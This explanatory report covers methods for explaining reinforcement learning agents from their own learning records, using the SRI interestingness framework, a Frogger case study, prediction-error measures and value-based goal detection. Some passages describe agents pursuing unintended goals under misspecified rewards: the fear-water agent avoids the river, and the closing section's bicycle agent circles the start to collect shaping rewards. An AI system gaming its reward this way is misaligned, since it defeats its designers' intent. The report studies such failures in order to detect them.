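# Introspection-based explanation of reinforcement learning agents: what an agent can report about its goals, preferences and uncertainty

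## What does an explanation layer read, and in what sense is that introspection?

Introspection-based explanation is a group of methods for describing what a reinforcement learning agent has learned, using records the agent produced while learning and acting. An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and then receives a reward, which is a number set by the designer's rule. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Training produces numbers that work well for choosing actions but explain those choices poorly. The explanation layer is a separate procedure that reads those numbers and a history of what the agent did, then reports to a person which situations the agent has rarely met, which it values most, and where its choices vary.

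People want such reports to decide whether to give the agent a task, and to find out before deployment whether its sensors, controls or reward need repair. A total score is little help with repairs because it doesn't show where the agent goes wrong.

### A corridor with four rooms

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the features that most distinguish reinforcement learning. A robot in a corridor of four rooms in a row can illustrate both. The robot starts in room 1, and room 4 holds a charging dock. If it moves left in room 1, it bumps into a wall and stays put. Entering room 4 earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

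The state is the information the agent has about its surroundings at a given moment, in this case the room number. The policy is the learned rule that gives each action's probability in each state. Before training, the robot might go left or right with equal probability, but after training it goes right almost every time. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto reduce the problem to three signals passing between agent and environment: states, actions and rewards. The reward alone defines the goal, and nobody tells the robot that there is a dock in room 4 or what a dock is for.

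A discount factor, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The 10 at the dock therefore counts in full for a robot about to step into room 4, as 9 for a robot one room further back, and as 8.1 at the start of the corridor. These figures are state values, written V(s): the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from state s. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the estimate of the discounted reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s. V(s) is the largest Q-value available in s. A fully trained robot would hold this table:

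| Room | Q(left) | Q(right) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Room 4 ends the episode, so nothing is left to collect there and its value is 0.

The agent reaches these numbers through prediction errors. A prediction error, also called a temporal-difference error, is the gap between the value the agent expected and the reward plus next value it then found:

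prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. Sutton and Barto's *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining and now expects to need another 35 minutes. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and the commuter can correct the first estimate without waiting to get home.

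Suppose the robot starts with every Q-value at zero, happens to walk straight to the dock on every run, and corrects each Q-value by half the error. The effect of the reward then spreads back one room per run. On the first run, only the last step produces an error, because the robot expected 0 and received 10, so Q(3, right) rises to 5. On the second run, the step from room 2 into room 3 has a next value of 5, discounted to 4.5, so Q(2, right) rises to 2.25. On the third run, the error in room 1 is 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.03, so Q(1, right) rises to about 1.01.

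Because of this seepage, the trained agent has preferences but no stored reasons for them. In room 1 its estimates are 8.1 for right and 7.29 for left, so it goes right. The table doesn't link the 8.1 to a dock at the far end of the corridor. A different corridor, where the next room gave a reward of 8.1 and ended the episode, would leave the same number. The agent also keeps no record of the runs that could distinguish the two corridors, because each update overwrites the previous estimate. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes such an agent as able to rank its actions but unable to identify the goals it is pursuing, pick out the situations that were hard to learn, or explain its ranking. A planner would have some of this information because it works through possible futures before acting, whereas the agents discussed here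 look up the current state and act.

### Two lines of research from 2019

One remedy is to keep some of the history. The workshop paper *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019) proposed a framework that searches an agent's interaction history (its states, actions, rewards and value estimates) for interestingness elements, which are situations or statistics worth showing to a person. The name comes from data mining, where analysts rank patterns by how interesting they are. Sequeira and colleagues wanted the elements to convey an agent's strategy, justify its decisions in particular situations, show its preferences and goals, and identify moments when it could use a person's advice.

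The longer paper by Sequeira and Gervasio followed in December. It gives formulas, tries them on a game, and reports a study of whether video clips chosen this way help people judge an agent. Others have since built on the scheme. For example, the system in *Interactive Explanations* (2021) implements the same three levels of analysis and lets users ask "why" and "why not" about an action.

A separate line of work began with the narrower question of how an agent can justify one action to someone who knows nothing about machine learning. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a small grid world an episodic memory of its own steps. From that memory, the agent computes and reports a probability of success, the chance that an action leads to completing the task. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*,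 note that a Q-value of −0.181 may be the best available and still mean nothing to a person sharing a home with a robot, whereas a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal is easy to understand.

The 2020 paper also adds a method that converts the Q-value directly into a probability, without using the memory. Cruz and colleagues call this method "introspection-based", meaning that it applies a formula to the agent's current numbers. SRI, whose framework they cite as related work, uses the word differently, for the analysis of an agent's whole history.

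### What goes into the record

The SRI explanation layer does not need a recording of every moment. It works from a set of tables that the agent updates as it goes. Suppose the corridor floor has become slippery, so that a move sometimes fails. The tables would hold:

- **Visit counts.** How often the agent met each state, took each action there, and arrived in each next state. Say 50 visits to room 2, 40 attempts to go right, and 36 arrivals in room 3.
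- **Estimated transitions.** One count divided by another: 36 out of 40 puts the chance of reaching room 3 at 0.9.
- **Average rewards.** A running mean for each action in each state.
- **Q-values and state values.** These come straight from the learning algorithm.
- **Average prediction errors.** Again one for each action in each state.
- **Time of last visit.** The most recent step at which the agent met each state, and the most recent step at which it took each action there.

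Most of what the explanation layer reads takes little extra computation to obtain. Value-based algorithms already have Q-values, model-based ones also estimate transitions and rewards, and counters and running averages provide the rest. The learning procedure doesn't change. If an algorithm never learns one of these quantities, the explanation layer omits the elements that need it.

The tables cover only what this agent experienced. If the robot never tried going left in room 3, the tables contain no estimate of what would happen, and a large reward it never found is missing from the averages. Sequeira and Gervasio accept this because they aim to analyse a particular history, not to assess whether the agent's model is accurate or its behaviour optimal.

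The analysis has three levels. Level 0 concerns the task, level 1 concerns the agent's interaction with the task, and level 2 combines data and findings from the other two.

| Level | Element | What it picks out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Task | Certain and uncertain transitions | Actions whose next state is easy or hard to predict | Estimated transitions |
| 0. Task | Reward outliers | Actions that paid far more or less than average | Average rewards |
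| 1. Interaction | Coverage | Share of all possible states that the agent met | Visit counts |
| 1. Interaction | Dispersion | How evenly visits spread over states | Visit counts |
| 1. Interaction | Frequent and infrequent situations | Common and rare states | Visit counts |
| 1. Interaction | Associated features | Parts of a state that often or rarely occur together | Visit counts |
| 1. Interaction | Feature rules | Features that tend to appear when certain others do | Visit counts |
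| 1. Interaction | Certain and uncertain executions | States where the agent's choice of action varies little or a lot | Visit counts |
| 1. Interaction | Ancient situations | States met early and not since | Time of last visit |
| 1. Interaction | Value outliers | Actions with unusually high or low expected return | Q-values |
| 1. Interaction | Mean prediction error | How well the agent predicts overall | Prediction errors |
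| 1. Interaction | Prediction outliers | Situations that are unusually hard or easy to learn | Prediction errors |
| 2. Combination | Local maxima and minima | Learned goals, and situations to avoid | State values, transitions |
| 2. Combination | Variance outliers | Risky states, where the next value may be much better or worse | State values, transitions, visit counts |
| 2. Combination | Likely sequences to maxima | The usual route from a chosen state to a learned goal | Transitions, state values, visit counts |
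| 2. Combination | Contradictory values | States where the Q-values favour different actions from the immediate rewards | Q-values, average rewards |
| 2. Combination | Contradictory goals | Learned goals that the designer did not intend | Local maxima, the designer's list of goals |

Unlike most of the other elements, contradictory goals can't be found from the agent's record alone, because the designer has to supply a list of goal states for comparison. Many of the other elements depend on a cut-off that a person chooses. In the game experiment, a state counted as frequent at 15,000 or more visits and as infrequent at 150 or fewer. Other cut-offs would have produced a different list of situations worth showing. Sequeira and Gervasio do not present their list of elements as complete or definitive.

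### The Frogger test bed

It is easier to judge reports like these when the agents' defects are known in advance. Sequeira and Gervasio built three such agents for a version of the arcade game Frogger. The player moves a frog from a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen, across a road with traffic and a second strip of grass, and then over a river by jumping from log to log. Lilypads line the far bank. The four actions move the frog north, south, east or west. Getting two frogs onto lilypads completes a level, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives per game and 100 moves to pass each level, and loses a life by running out of moves, getting hit by a car, jumping into the water or drifting off the screen on a log.

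The agents see very little of this. A state consists of four labels, one for what is visible in each direction. Each label is either empty, water, car, log, lilypad or the edge of the screen. "Empty" may mean grass or clear road. "Car" means that a car is somewhere within the agent's range of vision, but doesn't specify how far away it is. The labels also leave out the speed of the logs, so a jump towards a visible log can still end in the river.

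The rewards are 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for each death, −300 for running out of lives, and −1 for every time step. The optimized agent learns from these rewards with a range of vision that Sequeira and Gervasio tuned for high performance. The high-vision agent has the same rewards but sees cars from much further away, which represents a badly calibrated sensor. The fear-water agent has the optimized agent's range of vision, but dying in the river gives it a reward of −10,000 instead of −200, which represents a designer's mistake in specifying the reward.

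A rough calculation for a single jump, which either lands on a lilypad for a reward of 5,000 or ends in the water, shows how much that number matters. With a penalty of −200, the expected reward is positive unless the chance of drowning exceeds about 96%. With a penalty of −10,000, that threshold falls to one in three. A real crossing takes several jumps, each with its own risk.

The fear-water agent also starts with different Q-values from the other two agents. Theirs all start at 5,000, a common way to encourage exploration by making untried actions look attractive. Sequeira and Gervasio set the fear-water agent's to 0 to make it even less likely to find a lilypad by chance. Its behaviour therefore results from both a bad reward and weak exploration, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

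Each agent trained for 2,000 games with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts Q-values by prediction errors much as the corridor robot does. A game ended when the lives ran out or after 300 time steps. The agents then played another 2,000 games as a test, with these results:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for cars in own lane / adjacent lanes (pixels) | 60 / 40 | 140 / 120 | 60 / 40 |
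| Reward for dying in the river | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Starting Q-values | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Total lives lost | 3,460 | 4,326 | 6,000 |

The optimized agent dies mostly in the river. The high-vision agent is hit by cars least often but still does much worse, because it takes too long to cross and loses about 70% of its lives by running out of moves. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute its long spells on the road to caution. A likely reason that seeing further hurts is that the label "car" doesn't include distance, so at long range it applies much of the time and no longer distinguishes dangerous moments from safe ones.

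The fear-water agent never dies in the river, but it also never completes a level. It loses all three lives in each of the 2,000 games, 6,000 in total. It has learned to cross the road, but at the water's edge, stepping forward has a far lower value than any other move. The agent therefore turns away from the river and is usually killed by a car after leaving the middle strip of grass. A designer who looked only at river deaths would rate it the best of the three agents.

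### Training, testing or both

The explanation layer can read the history from training, testing, or both, and its report depends on which it reads. During training an agent has to explore, so it takes many actions that it will later drop. In the Frogger experiment, a temperature setting controlled how random the agents' choices were. It started high and fell over the 2,000 training games. In testing it stayed at its minimum, so the agents took the action with the highest Q-value.

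Suppose that, in the earlier corridor example without the slippery floor, the robot passes through room 2 a hundred times in training, going left 30 times, and a hundred times in testing, always going right. The share of left moves is 30% in the training history, 0% in the test history and 15% in the two combined. The explanation layer would report that the robot is often undecided in room 2 if it read the training history, but completely certain if it read the test history. Both reports are correct about the history they come from, but a reader who isn't told which history was used may easily draw the wrong conclusion.

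Sequeira and Gervasio see merit in analysing both training and test data. Training data captures difficulties the agent met while learning, which may no longer appear in its final behaviour. Test data is more representative of the policy it learned. For Frogger, they analysed all 4,000 training and test games together, but took video clips only from the test games so that viewers would not mistake errors made during exploration for lasting limitations.

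Combining the two has a drawback. Averaged over 100 repetitions of training, the optimized agent learned to reach lilypads, the goal of the game, only about five eighths of the way through, around game 1,250. A large part of its training record therefore describes an agent that had not yet learned that goal. The imbalance is greater for the fear-water agent. Once trained, it does not jump onto logs, so anything the explanation layer reports about its behavior on the river must come from training, before it learned to avoid the water.

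### What "introspection" means here

In robotics, "introspection" has an established engineering sense. In the robot architecture described in *Crossing Boundaries*, it means that components observe themselves, analyse what they observe and then adjust. The SRI framework covers the first two steps and mostly leaves adjustment to people.

Philosophers define introspection more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), few would call a process introspective unless it yields judgments about one's own mental states, not anyone else's, and those states are current or only just past. People can also gain self-knowledge from patterns in their past behaviour or from a readout of their brain activity, but an outsider could learn the same things in the same way.

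An explanation layer works from this kind of readout. Anyone with a copy of the tables could run the same analysis on this agent or another, so the analysis fails the condition about one's own mind. It also fails the condition about time, because the history may go back thousands of episodes. Both failures hold whether or not a Q-value is a mental state. The formula that Cruz and colleagues apply comes closer to meeting the condition about time, since its input is the agent's present values, but an outsider could apply it equally well.

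An explanation layer more closely matches what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls self/other parity accounts, on which people come to know their own minds by much the same means as they know other people's. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of their studies, the position of stockings on display influenced which pair shoppers picked, but the shoppers denied this when explaining their choice. Across such studies, people's accounts of their own behaviour closely resembled the guesses of outside observers. Parity remains contentious as a general theory of human self-knowledge, and its main proponents all leave room for some more direct awareness. An explanation layer, however, is built to learn about its own agent by the same means it would use to learn about another.

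In the rest of this report, "introspection" means analysis of the agent's own records. A further step selects which of the resulting interestingness elements to show a person. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the analyses help indicate important aspects of the agent's behaviour, but do not directly identify problems with its training or policy, or prescribe repairs. In the corridor example, the explanation layer would report room 3 as the state the robot values most, and the reader would have to work out that the reason is the dock next door.

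## Can the agent report how well it has learned?

An agent can report whether its estimates are still changing and which situations it has encountered, but this is different from being good at the task. In the Frogger experiment, the agent that never completed a level had by far the lowest prediction error.

### One error by hand, and two that cancel

Partway through training, the corridor robot is in room 2, where its Q-value for going right is 6. It moves to room 3, where the value estimate is 8, and receives no reward. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2, so the Q-value was too low and the update raises it. The explanation layer computes the mean prediction error by averaging the agent's running averages of these errors over all states and actions.

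Sequeira and Gervasio propose this number as a measure of how well an agent predicts the results of its actions, and suggest tracking its average during training. A falling average means that the agent is learning. If the average stays level or rises, either the training is going badly or the environment is hard to predict, perhaps only because the agent's observations leave out too much.

Averaging the errors with their signs measures something different from averaging their sizes. Suppose the dock is unreliable and gives a reward of 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. A well-trained robot in room 3 expects 10, so its errors are 20 − 10 = +10 and 0 − 10 = −10. The signed errors average zero because the estimate is right in the long run. Their sizes still average 10, since each outcome remains a surprise however much the robot trains.

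Prediction outliers are actions in particular states whose mean error is at least two standard deviations from the norm. They are more useful for repairs than the average error because they identify specific situations, which may show a user where the agent needs more training or lacks information. For example, the high-vision agent can't see cars about to enter the lane above when it is near the left edge of the road, and moving north there was among its least predictable situations.

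### The Frogger figures

The explanation layer produced these figures from each agent's 4,000 training and test games:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction error (± standard deviation) | 270 ± 277 | 196 ± 193 | 30 ± 96 |
| Prediction outliers | 12 | 27 | 6 |
| Distinct observations met | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Evenness of visits | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 8 | 20 | 35 |
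| Ancient situations | 2 | 6 | 16 |

Sequeira and Gervasio take the high errors of the first two agents as a sign that they had faced extreme situations, where the choice of action decided between a very high and a very low reward. This is plausible for an agent that keeps jumping towards lilypads, but the fear-water agent faced the most extreme reward, −10,000 for drowning. Their explanation works only if the errors depend on how many situations had extreme outcomes, since the average gives every action in every state equal weight and the fear-water agent soon stopped going near the river.

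Another possible explanation is the difference in starting Q-values, which were 5,000 for the first two agents and 0 for the fear-water agent. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, an uneventful first step with a reward of −1 gives an error of −1 + 0.9 × 5,000 − 5,000 = −501 for the first two agents and −1 for the fear-water agent.

A lifetime average includes these early errors however much the agent learns later. When the corridor robot starts from zero and corrects by half the error each time, its errors in room 3 are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, adding up to almost 20. Its estimate is within 0.1 of the correct value after seven runs, but its average error is still 0.2 after 100. A robot that started with the correct value would have an average error of 0, though both robots would end with practically the same estimate. In general, if the agent always corrects by the same fraction of the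 error, the signed errors for an action add up to the change in its Q-value divided by that fraction.

This rule also raises a doubt about what the Frogger figures measure. The published formula keeps the sign of each error. If the fear-water agent never reached a lilypad, all its rewards were negative, its Q-values could not end above 0, and its signed errors should average zero or less. But the published figure is +30. Either the agent reached some lilypads while exploring, or the figures average the errors' absolute values. The explanation based on starting values works only if the figures use absolute values, because signed errors of −501 would pull the average down.

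Even then, starting values can't explain all the differences in error, because the optimized and high-vision agents both started at 5,000 and their errors still differ. Exposure to extreme outcomes may explain that gap, and starting values may explain much of the larger gap to the fear-water agent. Someone could test this by training the optimized agent from 0 and the fear-water agent from 5,000, then comparing errors from only the last few hundred games.

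Part of the gap may also come from the formula, which divides by all possible states and actions, including those the agent never encountered. If those count as zero, an agent with less experience automatically gets a lower average. Adjusting for the number of distinct observations would shrink the gap between the optimized and fear-water agents from ninefold to about fivefold.

### What the agent has met, and how long ago

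A low error needs to be checked against the agent's experience, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an untrained corridor robot, with every Q-value at zero, only pushes against the wall in room 1. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 each time, even though it has learned nothing about the dock.

Coverage, the share of possible states that the agent met, would immediately reveal the problem with this robot. In Frogger, the fear-water agent met 194 distinct observations, far fewer than the other two. The high-vision agent met the most, probably because seeing cars from further away produces more combinations of labels rather than because it explored better. The counts are safer to use than the published percentages (9%, 9% and 6%). Six labels in four directions make 1,296 combinations, so 348 distinct observations would be 27%, and the printed formula adds up visits instead of counting distinct states.

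Dispersion measures how evenly those visits are spread. A robot that visited three rooms 100 times each would score 1, while one that visited them 80, 10 and 10 times would score about 0.58. In Frogger, dispersion hardly separates the agents. The best agent scored 0.78, and one that never finished a level scored 0.73.

Situations that the agent has visited rarely or not for a long time are more revealing. A situation counts as "ancient" if the agent last visited it within the first 40% of its history. The fear-water agent had 16 of these and the optimized agent had two, which Sequeira and Gervasio link to how quickly the fear-water agent learned to avoid the logs. An agent's estimates for ancient situations date from when it knew less about what came next, and no later visit has corrected them. If those situations are likely to come up in use, a user should treat the estimates as untested.

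### Why the change in error says more than its level

Researchers who build curiosity into agents faced the same problem decades ago. They wanted to reward an agent for finding something it could learn, so they needed a measure of learning that the agent could compute itself. They usually use the error in predicting the next observation rather than the next value, but a high error is ambiguous in either case.

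*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) recounts how the first systems, in 1990, rewarded prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. Work published in 1991 rewarded improvement instead, because an agent can always find high errors in random noise. In Schmidhuber's two extreme examples, an agent that stays in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise never does. The error is low in the dark room and high in front of the screen, but in both cases it is not falling and there is nothing left to learn.

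A fall in an agent's average error can also mislead. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot may switch from an activity with high errors, such as gripping objects, to one with low errors, such as following them with its camera. Its average error then falls even though it has learned nothing. They instead compare errors only between similar situations. When a robot on a baby's play mat was rewarded for reducing its error by this measure, it started with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

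An explanation layer also needs to track the trend in error separately for each group of similar states, to distinguish better predictions from a change in which states the agent visits. The fear-water agent's average error would drop once it stopped going near the river, even if its predictions about the road got no better.

Rising errors are also informative. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that rising errors can mean the task has changed or the agent is forgetting, and that both are good reasons to explore. They therefore recommend rewarding the size of the change in either direction, and note that learning progress has no standard formula. People seem to track something similar. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this when they let participants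 choose what to learn. A report to a user should still include the direction of the change, because usually only a rise in errors needs investigation.

Recent experiments support using the change in prediction error rather than its level, at least in noisy surroundings. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trains one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how large the first one's error was before its latest update. The agent's reward is the improvement on that earlier error. In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero within about 150 steps, so the agent gained no lasting reward from the random digits.

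Hou and colleagues also compared their method with six others on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. When they added an action that produced random observations, their agent's coverage fell by 12%, from 76.5% of the possible situations to 67%, while the other methods' coverage fell by between 33% and 86%. Without the noise, four of the six other methods covered more than theirs. With the noise, the next-best method covered 61%, but the gap between it and their method was smaller than the spread between their method's five runs.

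Adding up an agent's progress does not show how much it knows, either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with an agent that faces four unknown yes-or-no facts, and so 16 equally likely possibilities. It can learn all four facts at once, or only three, one at a time. If its score is the total change in the probabilities it assigns to the 16 possibilities, learning three facts singly scores 3 and learning all four together scores 1.875, so an agent that maximized this score would choose to know less. Measuring progress by the reduction in uncertainty avoids the problem, because four facts then count as 4 bits and three as 3.

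### Incongruity, the deep-learning version

For agents that use neural networks, *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) defines a measure called incongruity, which is the signed prediction error at each time step divided by the range of rewards in the task. In the original corridor, where rewards run from 0 to 10, the error of 1.2 would give an incongruity of 0.12. Dividing by the range makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare. The measure also applies to an agent that has finished training, so it tracks surprises during use instead of progress in learning.

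Sequeira and Gervasio computed it over 1,000 test runs for each of three agents, which played the paddle game Breakout, controlled a simulated hopping robot and fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The average was close to zero for all three. They attribute this to a lack of randomness in the rewards, but accurate estimates would give the same result in a random world, as the unreliable dock shows. An average near zero doesn't indicate skill either, because an agent that often fails can predict quite accurately how badly it will do. The StarCraft agent destroyed its main target in only 36% of its runs and lost all its units in 25%.

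Individual peaks in incongruity are more useful than the average. In StarCraft, incongruity was high when the agent gained aircraft or the enemy received reinforcements. An operator could use such peaks as an alert that events differ from what the agent expected.

### Which measurements would settle the rest

If prediction errors fall steadily within a group of similar situations, a user may conclude that the agent's estimates there are settling. Visit counts show which estimates rest on little or old experience. To find out whether the agent can do the task, the user needs its held-out performance, which is its score with learning switched off in conditions it didn't train on. In Frogger, the timing of the logs varied from game to game, and the 2,000 test games made the fear-water agent's failure obvious. The same games could test the estimates directly, by comparing each state value with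 the discounted reward that followed. A prediction error is a weaker check because it mostly compares one estimate with the next.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained each agent 100 times to draw its learning curves, but the interestingness figures describe a single history per agent. The standard deviations beside the errors appear to describe variation between states and actions within that one history, not variation between training runs. Running the same analysis on all 100 histories would show how much the averages vary, and whether a difference such as 270 against 196 comes from the agents' design or from luck.

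## Can the agent report what it wants?

An explanation layer can list the situations that an agent has learned to value most and least. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret the most valued ones as the agent's goals, and in Frogger this helped them identify the agent with the faulty reward. But high values don't always show what an agent pursues. Two agents can act identically while valuing different situations most. An agent can also value the right situations throughout training and then pursue a different goal in a new setting.

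### Value outliers, maxima and minima

The simplest report on preferences is a list of value outliers, which are actions whose Q-values are far from the table's average. For Frogger, the cut-off was two standard deviations. By this standard, the trained corridor robot has no outliers. Its best action, stepping from room 3 onto the dock, has a Q-value of 10, only 1.8 standard deviations above the average of about 8.3. This is because discounting makes Q-values fall gradually with distance from the dock.

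The explanation layer finds local maxima and minima by comparing each state's value only with the values of the next states the agent ever reached from it. A state is a local maximum, or learned goal, if its value is at least as high as all of theirs, and a local minimum, or situation to avoid, if its value is no higher than any of theirs. In the corridor, room 3 has a value of 10 and leads to room 2 (9) or the dock (0), so it is a maximum. Room 1 has a value of 8.1 and leads to room 2 or back to itself, so it is a minimum. Room 2 is neither a maximum nor a minimum.

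The maximum is the room before the dock because a state's value counts only the reward still to come. The same pattern appeared in Frogger, where the optimized agent's maxima were situations in which the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad.

The agent does not always try to avoid a minimum. Room 1 is a minimum only because it is furthest from the dock. The optimized agent's minima included the bottom corners of the screen and the restart states. A new frog appears in a restart state after the last one has died or reached a lilypad, so the agent enters one of its least valued situations every time it succeeds.

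The definition also ignores how often each transition occurred. If the agent moves from a state to a better one by chance, even once in thousands of games, that state is no longer listed as a maximum. A state can also stay on the list only because the agent never tried a better neighbour. Visit counts can show which maxima are based on little data.

### Likely paths from a minimum to a maximum

To describe how the agent gets from a bad situation to a good one, the explanation layer builds a graph of the agent's experience. Each state is a point, and an arrow joins two states if the agent ever went from one to the other. Each arrow's probability is the chance that the agent picks the action multiplied by the chance that the action leads to the next state. A version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then finds the most likely route from a chosen minimum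 to each maximum.

The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the robot on the slippery floor picks right 95% of the time and its moves succeed 90% of the time, each step has a probability of 0.855. The two-step route from room 1 to room 3 has a probability of 0.855 × 0.855, or about 0.73. Sequeira and Gervasio's printed formula adds the steps instead, which gives 1.71, an impossible probability. Adding would also make detours score higher than direct routes. The mistake may be only in the notation, because Dijkstra's algorithm does add step lengths, and it finds the most likely route if each length is the negative logarithm of the step's probability.

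If there are several maxima, the explanation layer picks the one with the highest product of route probability and state value. This rule works only when values are positive. Suppose two maxima both have a value of −100, and the agent reaches one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The products are −90 and −10, so the layer picks the less likely one. An agent that has received mostly penalties, such as the fear-water agent, could run into this problem.

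A route can also join steps that never followed one another. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Frogger, the same four labels can describe different places on the screen, so a computed route may enter a state in one place and leave it in another.

### Value and goal conduciveness

An agent that works from images or many continuous measurements rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so it is hard to list each state's neighbours. For agents that use neural networks, Sequeira and Gervasio define two scores that the explanation layer can compute at every time step.

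The first, called value, is the agent's state value rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

value = 2 × (V − lowest V) / (highest V − lowest V) − 1

The lowest and highest values come from all time steps of all recorded runs. In the corridor, rooms 1, 2 and 3 would score −1, −0.05 and 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the agent is near its goals, but the scale is relative, so some situation always scores 1, however badly the agent plays. Similarly, room 1 scores −1 although the robot values it at 81% of the maximum.

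The second score, goal conduciveness, measures how fast the value is rising or falling. The explanation layer first rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and estimates their slope, the change per time step, from the latest three steps. It then computes:

goal conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 × slope))

The sine and arctangent keep the score between −1 and 1. If the value rises by 0.1% of its range per step, the score is about 0.1. A rise of 1% gives 0.71 and a rise of 5% gives 0.98, so beyond a few per cent the score mostly shows the direction of change. In the corridor, each move raises the value by about half its range, so the score would be almost exactly 1. Sequeira and Gervasio consider falls in value especially interesting, because a sharp fall may mean that something unexpected has happened and that an operator should look.

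### Contradictory values and contradictory goals

Two further analyses compare what the agent has learned with what a person would expect. One looks for contradictory values, which are states where the Q-values favour different actions from the immediate rewards. Suppose room 2 of the corridor had a side door to a weak charger, which gave a reward of 3 and ended the episode. Going right earns nothing at once, so a person watching the rewards might expect the robot to take the door. But the Q-values favour going right, with 9 for that action and 3 for the door.

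To detect this, the explanation layer turns both sets of numbers into proportions. The door has 25% of the two actions' total Q-value and 100% of their total reward. The layer then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Here it is about 0.55. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the layer reports the state and the actions responsible. Simple proportions work only for positive numbers, so a task with penalties needs another scaling method, and the choice of method affects which states exceed the threshold.

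A contradictory value is often a sign of successful learning, since maximizing the discounted sum of rewards can mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. A contradictory goal, which is a local maximum that is not on the designer's list of goal states, is more worrying because the agent may have learned to seek something the designer did not intend.

For Frogger, the designer's list consisted of every situation with a lilypad directly ahead. The analysis of each agent's training and test games found:

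| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value outliers | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Local maxima | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Likely paths to maxima | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| Contradictory values | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Contradictory goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

None of the optimized agent's seven maxima contradicted the task, while all three of the fear-water agent's did. The high-vision agent also passed the check, although it completed far fewer levels than the optimized agent. It had learned to value the right situations but took too long to reach them.

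Sequeira and Gervasio take the optimized agent's 28 paths as a first sign that it understood the task better. But the number of paths may add little to the counts of minima and maxima. The optimized agent's four minima and seven maxima make 28 pairs, and the fear-water agent's two minima and three maxima make six, the same as their numbers of paths. The high-vision agent is an exception, with eight paths but only six pairs.

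### Why the fear-water agent valued the river bank

The fear-water agent's most valued situation had water ahead, a car behind, nothing to the right and the edge of the screen to the left, which means the frog was at the far left of the grass beside the river. This fits how the agent played, since it usually crossed the road on the right and then moved left to avoid cars. Its least valued situation was being surrounded by cars.

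The heavier penalty for drowning explains why the bank could be worth more than a log. If we ignore discounting and later play, a single jump stops being worthwhile when the risk of drowning reaches about 33%, compared with about 96% under the ordinary penalty.

The difference is more severe over a whole crossing. If a crossing takes four equally risky jumps, the chance of surviving all of them has to exceed two in three under the large penalty. Each jump can then carry a risk of at most about 10%, compared with 56% under the ordinary penalty. A frog that stays on the bank is usually killed by a car, for a reward of −200, but taking this into account only raises the limit for a single jump under the large penalty from 33% to 35%.

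The agent's starting Q-values of 0 may have contributed too, because everything in the game except the lilypads has a negative reward. A state in which the agent had hardly tried some action would keep a value near 0, which could be higher than the values of states it had explored thoroughly. The agent's drift to the left suggests that it preferred that side, but visit counts for the three maxima would be a stronger check.

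### How a changed reward can move the maxima

In Frogger, the maxima led to the right diagnosis. A common way of speeding up training, adding small rewards for progress, offers a test of whether they must always do so. Adding these rewards carelessly changes what the agent learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent earned a reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards its destination but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

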